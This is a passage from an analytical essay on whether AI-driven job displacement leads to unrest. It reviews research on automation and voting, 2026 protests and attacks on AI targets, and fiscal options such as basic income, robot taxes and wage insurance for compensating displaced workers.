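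In the 2016 presidential election, support for the Republican candidate was higher in areas more exposed to automation, even after allowing for import competition and offshoring. Frey and his co-authors calculated that if exposure had not increased in the years just before it, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, making her president.

The election was so close that almost any small influence on voters could have decided it. Trump won the three states by fewer than 78,000 votes out of almost 14 million, so about 39,000 people in the right places could have changed the result by switching sides.

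The comparison also depends heavily on one industry, since carmakers owned more than a third of American industrial robots. The federal government rescued General Motors and Chrysler in 2009, and Barack Obama campaigned on the rescue in 2012. Car-making areas may have swung towards the Republicans in 2016 partly because gratitude for the rescue had faded. Because the study compares areas, it cannot show that the extra Republican voters were the people who had lost work.

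### The radical right in Europe

*Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), by Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, covers individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

A voter's current job can understate their vulnerability to automation, because a welder who took a job at a petrol station after being replaced by a robot will look safe from robots. Anelli and his co-authors therefore estimated which jobs a person of the same background would probably have had before robots spread. For example, someone who would have had a 40% chance of a factory job with an automation score of 0.8 and a 60% chance of an office job with a score of 0.3 gets a score of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. They then multiplied each person's score by the pace of robot adoption in that person's country.

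People more vulnerable to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for traditional values, exposure to globalisation, hostility to immigrants and worries about status. Comparing regions hid much of the economic distress, because automation creates winners and losers within the same region.

Later studies complicate the idea that losing a job to a machine makes people vote for populists. *The Declining Middle* (Kurer, 2020) followed individuals in three rich democracies and concluded that right-wing populists gained more from people who felt they were slipping behind others than from people who had become poor. *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, 2022) studied British workers between 1997 and 2017. It found that most workers with at least a medium level of education gained from digital technology, and that those who gained became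 more likely to vote and to support the governing party. *No Rage Against the Machines* (Zhang, 2019), an American experiment, found that telling people about automation made them more worried about jobs but did not change the policies they wanted.

The robot studies suggest that automation can change who governs. But even if robots did increase the vote for populists, that is not evidence that automation leads to riots.

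### Has AI displaced many workers?

Any effect of AI on employment is still small, and economists disagree about whether there is one. The clearest signs concern young people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth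 hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, sees no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.2% in June, with about as many job openings as unemployed workers. McCrory found that unemployment had not risen faster in occupations where people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to automate many of the tasks. He does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027.

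By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. According to the headline, he was wrong, but the period he named runs until 2030.

McCrory's result and the gap for young workers may both be real. Unemployment statistics classify people by their previous occupation, which new entrants to the labour market don't have, so a graduate who never gets a first job as an analyst isn't counted as an unemployed analyst. Unemployment by occupation could therefore look normal even if firms were hiring fewer beginners.

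How firms reduce employment may also affect the risk of unrest. The threshers of 1830 knew which machine had replaced their winter work and which farmer owned it. A graduate who gets no reply to 200 job applications can't tell whether the cause is AI, high interest rates or a weak application, and may never meet the other applicants.

### The economists' letter and the polls

Many economists expect larger effects later. On 13 July 2026, Stanford University's digital economy lab published an open letter signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the letter says AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could cause a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time. It lists large-scale job displacement among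 the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities.

The letter is compatible with McCrory's essay, which came out the following week, because they cover different periods. McCrory was describing the labour market of 2026 and the year ahead, while the signatories were describing what could happen over ten years. The number of signatures shows how many experts take a risk seriously, not how likely they think it is.

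The public is uneasy too. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compares five surveys. In one of them, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

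Far fewer people seem to fear for their own jobs. In the Boston Fed's December 2025 survey, just over 10% of workers feared losing their job to AI. The questions and dates differ, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the 73%, but the gap is large. Much of the public's unease about AI may have little to do with employment.

### What work is worth to people

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) examines how workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI see politics. For the study, the polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, Denmark, India and the United States in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs holds one of his two posts, supported the survey.

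Jacobs starts from a puzzle in the research on robots. If people suffer because they lose income, they should vote for parties that promise more generous benefits. Many have instead supported right-wing parties that often do not promise them, and generous welfare states have not prevented this. One possible reason is that people lose more than money when they lose a job. Jacobs writes the payment that would persuade someone to stop working as

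T* = M + (N_W − N_NW)/α,

where M is the person's pay, N_W is the non-monetary value of working, N_NW is the corresponding value of life without the job, and α is how much an extra unit of money matters to that person. Someone who works only for pay would leave for M. Someone who earns 50,000, and for whom the job's purpose and company are worth another 10,000, would want 60,000, and would still feel worse off if the government replaced the whole salary.

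Jacobs sorted workers into groups by asking how important various features of work were to them. He also asked whether they would leave their job for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%. About three quarters said they would leave for their full salary or less, but a fifth refused even 120%.

| What the worker values most | Share of classified workers | Would refuse 120% of salary | Expects AI to harm national politics (standard deviations from average) |
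|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | +0.19 |
| Purpose, learning, contribution | 33% | 23% | −0.02 |
| Community | 23% | 17% | −0.03 |
| Status | 17% | 17% | −0.16 |

(The overall figure of a fifth is higher than most of those in the table because it includes workers who did not fit any group.)

The share of workers in each group is surprisingly similar across incomes and occupations. Intrinsic motives (the second row) matter most to 32% of low-income workers and 34% of high-income ones. The differences between countries are larger. Pay matters most to 38% of the Americans but only 19% of the Danes, perhaps because Danes have more generous social insurance.

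The last column shows that people who work mainly for pay are the most pessimistic about what AI will do to their country's politics. But pessimism rises more with expected job losses among people with other motivations. Among workers who expected severe harm to jobs in their industry, those motivated by purpose scored 0.98 standard deviations above average on this measure, compared with 0.84 for those motivated by pay. In the British part of the survey, workers who expected such harm were also more likely to say that the political and economic system was rigged.

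By contrast, workers who thought AI was likely to replace them were less pessimistic about its effect on politics. Jacobs found that many of them were optimistic about AI in general. For example, 44% of the purpose-motivated workers who expected AI to replace their own job also expected it to increase the amount of work in their industry. They may expect to move to a better job rather than become unemployed.

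The survey did not find the link with populism that the robot studies found. In all four groups, workers who expected AI to replace them did not differ significantly from other workers in their intention to vote for a right-wing or populist party. This may be because most of them have not yet lost anything, or because white-collar workers, who expect replacement more often than manual workers do (40% compared with 29%), react differently from factory workers.

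Jacobs stresses that all these results are correlations. People who already distrust politicians may expect the worst from AI, or a gloomy temperament may explain both attitudes. The survey questions may also create part of the pattern, since someone who dislikes AI will probably give negative answers about its effects on both jobs and politics. The Indian respondents took part online and were much more educated than the country's workforce. Expecting AI to harm a country's politics also does not imply a willingness to riot.

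### What the protests and attacks were about

What people have done is more direct evidence. *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 analysis of AI and political violence, uses the researcher Mauro Lubrano's three kinds of grievance against technology. Material grievances include lost work, exploitation and inequality. Ontological grievances concern the loss of meaning and identity, and existential grievances concern the fear that technology threatens humanity or nature. Displacement is mainly a material grievance, though Jacobs's findings suggest that it can also cause ontological ones.

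The main events of 2026 had the following stated grievances.

| Month | Event | Stated grievance | Was it about jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home | Human extinction | No |
| April | Shots at an Indianapolis councillor's home | A proposed data centre | No |
| May | Rally by *New York Times* staff | AI protections, pay, health care, hybrid work | Partly |
| July | Acid attack on a Microsoft building site | Climate, lost work, stolen content, deaths | Partly |
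| September | Strike vote by security guards | Unfair labour practices | No |
| September | Protest in Poland | AI, robots and the labour market | Yes |
| September | Ransacking of AI offices in Montreal | "Burn the data centers" | Not stated |
| October | Call for a national walkout in the US | "Freeze AI" | Not specifically |

#### Fear of extinction

The most serious attack on a person was unrelated to employment. On 10 April, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. *Rising Anti-AI Sentiment Ignites Violent Attacks Against Tech Leaders, Local Officials* reports that the criminal complaint gives his motive as fear of AI's "purported risk to humanity" and "impending extinction". Within a week, somebody fired shots at the same house. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing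 for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that the man accused of the firebombing has pleaded not guilty and that there have been several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

A week before the firebombing, Italian police arrested a 26-year-old in Rome on suspicion of preparing terrorist attacks. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, describes him as an admirer of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people in a campaign against modern technology. The suspect's motive was anarcho-primitivism, whose followers want to abandon industrial civilisation. He would presumably object to automation whether it created jobs or destroyed them.

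Attacks by individuals are political violence but not unrest, because one person with a grudge can attack an executive even in a country where almost everyone is content.

#### Data centres

Many other grievances concern the data centres that run AI. The Indianapolis gunfire followed a dispute over a proposed data centre. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies extremism, finds that most violent rhetoric threatens data centres themselves, and that local officials who decide on new ones often face abuse. As executives hire more guards, attackers may turn to these officials, who have little protection.

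People who live near data centres have material reasons to object to them besides jobs. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites an official Virginia study which found that the new power stations and lines needed for future demand could add $14–37 a month to a typical household's electricity costs, although data centres were paying their full share at the time. In west London, where data centres had taken up much of the grid's capacity, some housing developers were told in 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. In Chile, a court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre because the company's assessment left out the effect of climate change on the local water supply.

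These disputes come from investment in automation, not from its effect on employment, so they would exist even if AI replaced no workers, and they may arise much earlier than any revolt by displaced workers. They can also slow capital formation. Ireland, where data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024, now requires new ones to provide their own generating or storage capacity, which makes them more expensive to build.

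#### Sabotage

Two of the events in the table were attacks on property by groups, which count as unrest. In July, activists from the climate group Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with an acidic mixture at a Microsoft data centre under construction in Amsterdam. According to ServerNews' *Экоактивисты забросали кислотными «бомбочками» строящийся ЦОД Microsoft в Нидерландах* (2026), they wanted to make its concrete and steel corrode faster. The group accused data centres and AI of worsening the climate crisis, depriving people of work, stealing content and contributing to deaths. This is the closest parallel to machine-breaking in the 2026 record, but the Luddites in Yorkshire attacked the machines that were replacing them, while these were climate activists who listed job losses among several complaints.

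In September, protesters ransacked the offices of two AI organisations in Montreal. Darth Sahara's *В Монреале разгромили офисы двух ИИ-компаний и оставили призыв «Сожгите дата-центры»* (2026) identifies one of them as Mila, Quebec's AI research institute. The protesters left behind the slogan "Burn the data centers", which doesn't state a reason for the attack. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, connects it with growing anxiety about an AI doomsday.

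Demonstrators also burned down a data centre in Kathmandu during Nepal's 2025 protests, disrupting internet access across the country, but their reasons were unrelated to AI. The Soufan Center (2025) attributes the recent youth protests in Nepal, Kenya and Madagascar to problems such as inequality, corruption and high unemployment. It warns that AI data centres could become symbolic targets if people come to blame AI for unemployment.

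#### Strikes and peaceful protests

Where job loss has been the main grievance, people have protested peacefully. In September, robots took part in a demonstration in Poland organised by Democratism, a group that wants a debate on "how AI and robotisation affect the labour market", according to AFP's *Robots protest rampant AI in Poland* (2026).

Members of the *New York Times* Guild rallied outside the newspaper's offices on 20 May for job protection, but also for affordable health care, guaranteed hybrid work and pay rises that kept up with the cost of living. Smith (2026), in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, sees such workplaces as the start of a wider conflict and urges workers to organise beyond the limits of labour law. Smith writes as a sympathiser calling for action, and the rally itself was ordinary union activity.

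Headlines about strikes at AI companies can also be misleading. In September, about 14,000 security guards in California, whose workplaces include the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, authorised a strike. They work for contractors such as Securitas and complained of unfair labour practices, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). AI was not replacing them, and the threats against AI companies have probably increased demand for guards.

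The walkout planned for 20 October had broader aims. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out so that ordinary people, rather than the heads of technology companies, would decide the future of AI. Its partners included a nurses' union, climate groups and organisations worried about catastrophe, and its page prominently quotes someone who believes AI could kill all humans. A coalition this wide can attract people who disagree about what is wrong with AI. The call is not evidence of how many people walked out or why.

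*Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that many American trade unions see reasons to support the AI industry. Unions of electricians and construction workers, for example, gain members when companies build data centres. The investment boom divides organised labour because it employs some workers now and may displace others later. This could change when the building stops. Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* describes a backlash that began with data centres and has spread to technology workers, some of whom are forming or joining unions.

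### How much of the unrest comes from displacement?

Very little of the unrest so far can be traced to people losing jobs to automation. People worried about jobs held rallies, which are part of normal politics. Those who committed violence or sabotage mostly gave other reasons. Amsterdam is the one clear exception, and even there job loss was only part of the complaint. None of these events resembles the Swing riots, in which thousands of people attacked the machines that had taken their work.

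GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, says that most attacks on AI targets are low-profile and often go unnoticed, so the known cases may not be typical. American law-enforcement agencies warned of "anti-tech" extremism in May 2026, but that label does not distinguish people who fear unemployment from people who fear human extinction. OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) adds that treating criticism of AI as a security problem has implications for civil liberties.

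People's stated motives may also be incomplete. Someone who has lost a career may find it more dignified to talk about saving humanity. The Soufan Center found that calls to destroy data centres "before they destroyed people's livelihoods" were among the most common themes in online discussions hostile to them. This suggests more anger about jobs than the attacks reveal, but angry posts take little effort to write. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* advises analysts to look for a specific target, reconnaissance and the ability to act, instead of treating every hostile comment as a plan.

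The most important limitation is that AI has not yet displaced many people. American unemployment is 4.2%, so there are few displaced workers who could revolt, and most of them can probably find other jobs. One would therefore expect calm now whether or not mass displacement leads to unrest.

Unrest could still come before the job losses. Jedlička compares the expectation of advanced AI to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. The Soufan Center similarly thinks that AI's perceived effect on employment may matter more than its actual effect. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. If so, executives who predict mass unemployment may be making unrest more likely, even when they mean their predictions as warnings.

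The events of 2026 support part of this argument. People have attacked AI companies and data centres over harms they expect but have not yet suffered. So far, though, fear of extinction has led to the most serious violence, while fear of unemployment has mainly led to rallies and union demands.

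## Can governments compensate displaced workers without cutting investment?

Few people have lost work to AI so far, so governments still have time to decide what they would do if many did. They could tax the income from machines and give the money to displaced workers. This might prevent unrest, but it could also reduce investment, because owners save part of that income and their saving pays for new machines.

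### How much can a government take?

At a later stage of the earlier automation breakaway example, output is still 100, but people's earnings have fallen from 70 to 14. The other 86 goes to the owners of capital and artificial labour, who save 25% of it, or 21.5. Continued automation requires investment of 15, which leaves a surplus of 6.5.

Each unit of tax on owners reduces their saving by 0.25. If displaced workers spend everything they receive, the government can collect 6.5/0.25 = 26 before saving falls to 15. That is a tax of about 30%. If the recipients save 12% of the money, total saving falls by only 0.13 for each unit of tax, and the limit rises to 6.5/0.13 = 50, a tax of about 58%. In general, the most the government can transfer is

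T = B/(sₒ − sᵣ),

where B is the surplus as defined in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, sₒ is the owners' saving rate and sᵣ is the recipients' saving rate. If recipients saved a larger share than owners, as the young workers in "Robots Are Us" do, the tax would increase investment.

The same calculation at other stages of automation gives the following limits.

| People's earnings | Earnings lost | Largest transfer if recipients save nothing | Largest transfer if recipients save 12% |
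|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | 49 | 19 | 37 |
| 14 | 56 | 26 | 50 |
| 0 | 70 | 40 | 77 |

When the economy has just reached breakaway, people have lost 30 in earnings, but any tax on owners would push owners' saving below 15. By relying on the 4.8 that people still save from their wages, the government could transfer about 19. It could replace all lost earnings only at full automation, and only if recipients saved some of the money.

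These figures assume that output and saving rates do not change. If owners respond to the tax of 26 by saving 22% of their remaining income instead of 25%, they save 13.2, which is 1.8 less than the required investment. If the tax also discourages production and output falls to 95, the government can take at most about 22, even at the original saving rate. If output instead grows to 110 and required investment stays the same, the limit rises to about 35.

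The example also assumes that saving is scarce. In a slump caused by too little spending, transfers would raise investment, as wage subsidies do in Fornaro and Wolf's model. The government would not have to choose between compensating workers and maintaining investment until the economy recovered.

### Basic income and the capital stock

In *Universal Basic Income*, Daruich and Fernández (2022) simulate how saving would respond if every American adult received $8,000 a year in 2000 prices, or about $1,000 a month in 2020 prices, regardless of need or work. This universal basic income would initially cost 18% of GDP, and the government in their model pays for it by raising taxes on wages.

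In the long run, the capital stock falls by 26.9% and GDP by 19.9%. Half of the fall in GDP comes from the loss of capital, and the rest from people working fewer hours and having fewer skills. Higher taxes leave people less to save, and parents give their grown-up children 32% less money. After-tax income inequality falls by about half, but people who are adults when the policy starts lose the equivalent of 6% of their consumption on average. People born after the economy has fully adjusted lose 22%.

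To see how much of this harm came from the loss of capital, Daruich and Fernández reran the model with a fixed capital stock and interest rate, as if foreigners made up any shortfall in saving. Adults then gained 2.4%, and the long-run loss shrank to 4.2%. The fixed capital stock kept wages up. It also protected revenue from capital taxes, so the government didn't have to raise taxes on wages as much.

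Much depends on which tax the government uses. In Daruich and Fernández's model, every generation gained on average when a consumption tax financed the basic income. They attribute the gain to replacing wage taxes with consumption taxes, not to the basic income itself. In the breakaway example, a consumption tax could also leave owners' saving unchanged. Owners consume 64.5 of their 86. If the government took 26 by taxing their consumption, and they responded only by consuming less, they would still save 21.5. But they might instead save less or spend their money abroad. A tax on everyone's consumption would also take back part of what displaced workers had received.

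Luduvice (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs*, also studies a basic income funded by a consumption tax, but one that replaces existing benefits such as food assistance and tax credits for low earners. Luduvice finds that small and large payments have opposite effects.

| | Existing benefits | $1,440 a year per household | $12,000 a year per household |
|---|---|---|---|
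| Capital | 100 | 115.1 | 94.6 |
| Output | 100 | 113.6 | 92.2 |
| Employment rate | 78.0% | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Consumption tax | 4.3% | 5.8% | 23.6% |

The small payment costs the same in total as the benefits it replaces. Because everybody gets it, poor households receive less than before, but they no longer lose benefits when they earn or save more, so they work and save more. When Luduvice abolished only the limits on how much savings benefit recipients can have, more people qualified for benefits, fewer worked, and capital fell by 11%. The increase in capital under the full reform therefore comes from its other parts, including the less generous benefits, which makes the reform a poor model for compensating people who cannot find work.

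The large payment makes people more secure, so they save less for emergencies. Capital falls by 5.4%, far less than in the model by Daruich and Fernández. Luduvice's payment is smaller in total because it goes to each household rather than each adult, and it is funded by a tax on consumption. Luduvice also leaves out parents' decisions about their children's skills. In a third model, Awal and Hashmi (2025) include entrepreneurs, who do much of the economy's investing, and find that a basic income of $10,000 financed by income taxes lowers both capital and output.

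All three models describe an economy in which most people can find a job. In a highly automated economy, taxes on wages would raise little money, but it would matter less if people chose to work fewer hours, so the loss of capital is the more relevant result. Daruich and Fernández tried to approximate automation by making people in their model more likely to lose their jobs. The basic income then did less harm to people who were already adults, but more harm to later generations.

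### What the United States could afford

AI could make compensation easier to finance by speeding up economic growth. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate how much this would help the American government. Without additional effects of AI, they expect federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 30 years. They then consider four scenarios in which tax and benefit laws stay roughly as they are.

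| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Reduction in debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | 49 |
| Job losses, with new jobs emerging | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth | 49 |
| Permanent displacement | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49 |

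The last scenario has twice as much extra growth as the others, which leaves GDP 35% higher than it would otherwise have been. Yet debt falls by no more than in the second and third scenarios, because the United States taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of 15% on the additional capital income, compared with about 26% on all the income of the richest fifth. If the richest fifth received the extra income as a mixture of wages and profits, debt would fall by 94% of GDP. Under current law, automation would therefore reduce government revenue as a share of national income just as more people needed the government's help.

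Even the reductions in the table may not happen. In the scenario with shared gains, 30 of the 39 points of reduction come from the assumption that public spending grows more slowly than GDP. Pensions already in payment, for example, rise with prices, not wages. Voters might not accept pensioners falling further and further behind everyone else.

A basic income would cost far more than the growth dividend. Paying everyone $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

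Higher taxes on capital could pay for some of this compensation, and most of the burden would fall on wealthy people. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, cites Federal Reserve figures showing that the richest tenth of households hold 59% of American wealth and the poorer half hold less than 3%. But Dynan and colleagues warn that higher taxes on capital would reduce saving and investment, especially if owners could move their money to countries with lower taxes.

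The effect on investment depends on which capital income the government taxes. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the current tax rate is roughly 10% on new investments that only just pay for themselves, and 28% on income from existing assets and unusually high profits. Taxing the profits of an existing data centre, or profits far above what investors needed to go ahead, should discourage few new projects. Owners would still have less to save, so the limit in the breakaway example would remain.

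A cheaper option is wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have had to take a lower-paid job. An American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade used to pay participants aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year. A study cited by Dynan and colleagues found that the insurance substantially increased employment and earnings in the short run. Because it rewards people for taking a job, it suits a transition in which new jobs keep appearing. It does not help people who cannot find work, and other low-paid workers may think it unfair that a colleague gets extra money for having once earned more.

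Dynan and colleagues see a case for starting such programmes on a small scale now, or for passing laws that trigger them automatically. For example, Congress could require the government to start buying shares if capital's share of income passes a certain level. Waiting is risky because owners may become rich enough to block taxes on themselves. Some owners also see an advantage in acting early. Dynan and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's warning to billionaires that if they do not support well-designed taxes, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob."

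### Does spending prevent unrest?

Amodei's argument assumes that redistribution keeps people calm. The best evidence comes from governments that cut spending instead. *Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) examined budget cuts and unrest in Europe between 1919 and 2008, counting anti-government demonstrations, riots, assassinations, general strikes and attempted revolutions.

In a 2011 draft of the study, the average country had slightly fewer than 1.5 incidents of unrest a year when government spending was rising, almost 2 when the government cut spending by at least 1% of GDP, and more than 3 when it cut spending by at least 5%. Unrest was therefore about twice as frequent when cuts were large, but that meant only one or two more incidents a year, most of them far less serious than a revolution.

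A recession can lead to both budget cuts and riots, so this comparison does not show that cuts cause unrest. Ponticelli and Voth still found the relationship after adjusting for the state of the economy, and when they looked separately at cuts that governments had chosen to make. They also used neighbouring countries' past budget policies to predict a country's own cuts, assuming that a neighbour's budget affects unrest at home only through those cuts. This assumption is open to doubt, because cuts next door may lead to protests that spread across the border, as revolutions did in 1830.

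The causes of individual incidents provide another check. For 1980–95, when these causes could be traced from the sources, only demonstrations against austerity became more common after cuts, as one would expect if people were reacting to the cuts themselves. This finding comes from a passage from the draft in Crooked Timber's *Austerity and Social Protest* (2011).

Over the past century, spending cuts led to much more protest than tax rises did. This is encouraging for a government that wants to tax capital to pay for compensation, but those tax rises did not fall only on a small group of very rich owners, who can lobby or leave instead of protesting. The link between cuts and unrest appears only in democracies, perhaps because people elsewhere are more afraid to protest.

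The study concerns people who lost something the state used to give them, so it doesn't show that a new payment would calm people who have lost their jobs. But it suggests that a government should avoid promising a basic income it cannot sustain. If a basic income reduced investment so much that the government later had to cut the payments, the cut might provoke the unrest they were meant to prevent.

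More direct evidence comes from India, where a national programme guarantees rural households up to 100 days of paid work a year. Thiemo Fetzer found in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?* (2020) that poor monsoons used to lead to more insurgent violence, and that this link largely disappeared after the programme began. Dal Bó and Dal Bó's theory predicts such an effect for payments tied to work. Fetzer's study does not show whether an unconditional payment would have worked as well.

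Compensation has been less successful at changing how people vote. Jacobs cites research by Jane Gingrich and Thomas Kurer which found that welfare benefits did not stop workers displaced by technology from drifting towards populist parties. One reason may be that benefits don't make up for the loss of purpose and status. Another may be that they mainly help the poor, while right-wing populists gained more among people who were only slipping behind.

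Cutting benefits may still make populists more popular. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), Fetzer found that support for the UK Independence Party grew more among the people and places that lost more from Britain's benefit cuts after 2010. So benefits might prevent some discontent, but not all of it. Voting for a populist is not unrest, though, so a government could keep the peace even if it failed to win back displaced workers' votes.

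### Slowing adoption

A government could also slow automation so that fewer people need compensation at any one time. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi make an economic case for this in *Inefficient Automation* (2022). Displaced workers take time to find new work and cannot easily borrow against their future earnings, and firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate.

Suppose that automating an office reduces workers' income by 10 this year, while they look for other jobs, and raises it by 12 next year. At an interest rate of 5%, the 12 is worth 11.4 today, so automation looks worthwhile. But a worker who cannot borrow and is struggling to pay the rent might value next year's 12 at no more than 8 today. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government that cannot fully support such workers should slow automation, even if it does not care about inequality.

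Slower automation also requires less investment. If automating more tasks accounts for 2 of the required 15 in the breakaway example, pausing automation completely would lower required investment to 13 and raise the largest possible transfer from 26 to 34. But output would grow more slowly, which would reduce what the government can transfer later.

The argument for slowing AI down is strongest when displaced workers will eventually find good jobs and mainly need time. It weakens if the government can give or lend them enough to live on in the meantime. It fails if AI will soon be able to do the new jobs too, since a slowdown would then only postpone the loss. AI companies would object to a slowdown, and so would people who expect AI to produce better medicines and governments that fear falling behind a military rival. According to Dynan and colleagues, some supporters of a tax on AI or computing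 power want it partly to slow AI down so that society has time to adjust.

### Taxing robots

A tax on robots raises money and discourages firms from replacing people. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles asked in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) whether this is better than taxing the rich. In their model, older workers in routine jobs cannot retrain, while young people can choose an occupation that robots do not threaten. The tax system cannot treat people differently by occupation, but a tax on robots keeps up demand for routine workers, which raises their wages relative to other people's.

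Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that governments should tax robots until the existing routine workers have retired. A permanent tax would encourage young people to enter occupations with no future. The case for the tax therefore depends on young people having safer occupations to choose from. If AI could do every job, a robot tax would protect jobs only by making production more expensive.

In 2017, after Bill Gates proposed a robot tax, the economist Lawrence Summers objected that robots create wealth and that it makes little sense to single them out when many other technologies also replace workers. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a robot. They would face the same problem with a tax on AI companies, because banks, shops and carmakers all use AI.

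A more modest reform would be to tax equipment and labour more equally. The American tax rate on new investment in equipment is about 6%, according to Dynan and colleagues, whereas abolishing payroll taxes would reduce the cost of employing someone by roughly 15%. Firms therefore have a tax incentive to automate even when a machine is no cheaper than a worker before tax. The reform would prevent some displacement that adds little to output, but it would also reduce the return on saving.

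A robot tax does not always reduce investment. In Gasteiger and Prettner's model, where only workers save, the tax can raise output per person in the long run because higher wages let workers save more, and some of that saving goes into ordinary capital. If owners do most of the saving, as in the breakaway example, the tax is more likely to leave the economy with fewer machines of every kind.

### Buying workers' consent

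Firms and workers can sometimes agree on compensation without the government. In 1960, dockworkers on the US West Coast still loaded most cargo by hand, and their union enforced rules that required more workers than the job needed. Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, the union gave up many of these rules and let employers introduce new machinery. In return, employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years to fund early retirement and a minimum income, and promised not to lay off any fully registered dockworker because of the new methods.

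The agreement protected investment because the payments came out of the savings from mechanisation, and those savings turned out to be much larger than the payments. Employers could plan ahead without fearing that workers would obstruct the machines. Trade was also growing, so there was more work than the union had expected.

The guarantees did not cover less senior dockworkers, some of whom complained that the union had sold the jobs of the next generation. A single payment did not settle the dispute permanently, because the technology continued to improve. By the late 1960s, shipping containers had reduced the need for dockworkers much further, and in 1971 the union began a strike that closed West Coast ports for a total of 134 days.

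Such buy-outs work when a well-organised group can block automation, its employers expect large gains from it, and both sides know who stands to lose. Dockworkers could shut down a port. Translators or call-centre workers have much less leverage if a firm can switch to AI without their cooperation. Graduates who never get a first job have even less, since no employer needs their consent and no union represents them. Compensation for these people would have to come from taxes.
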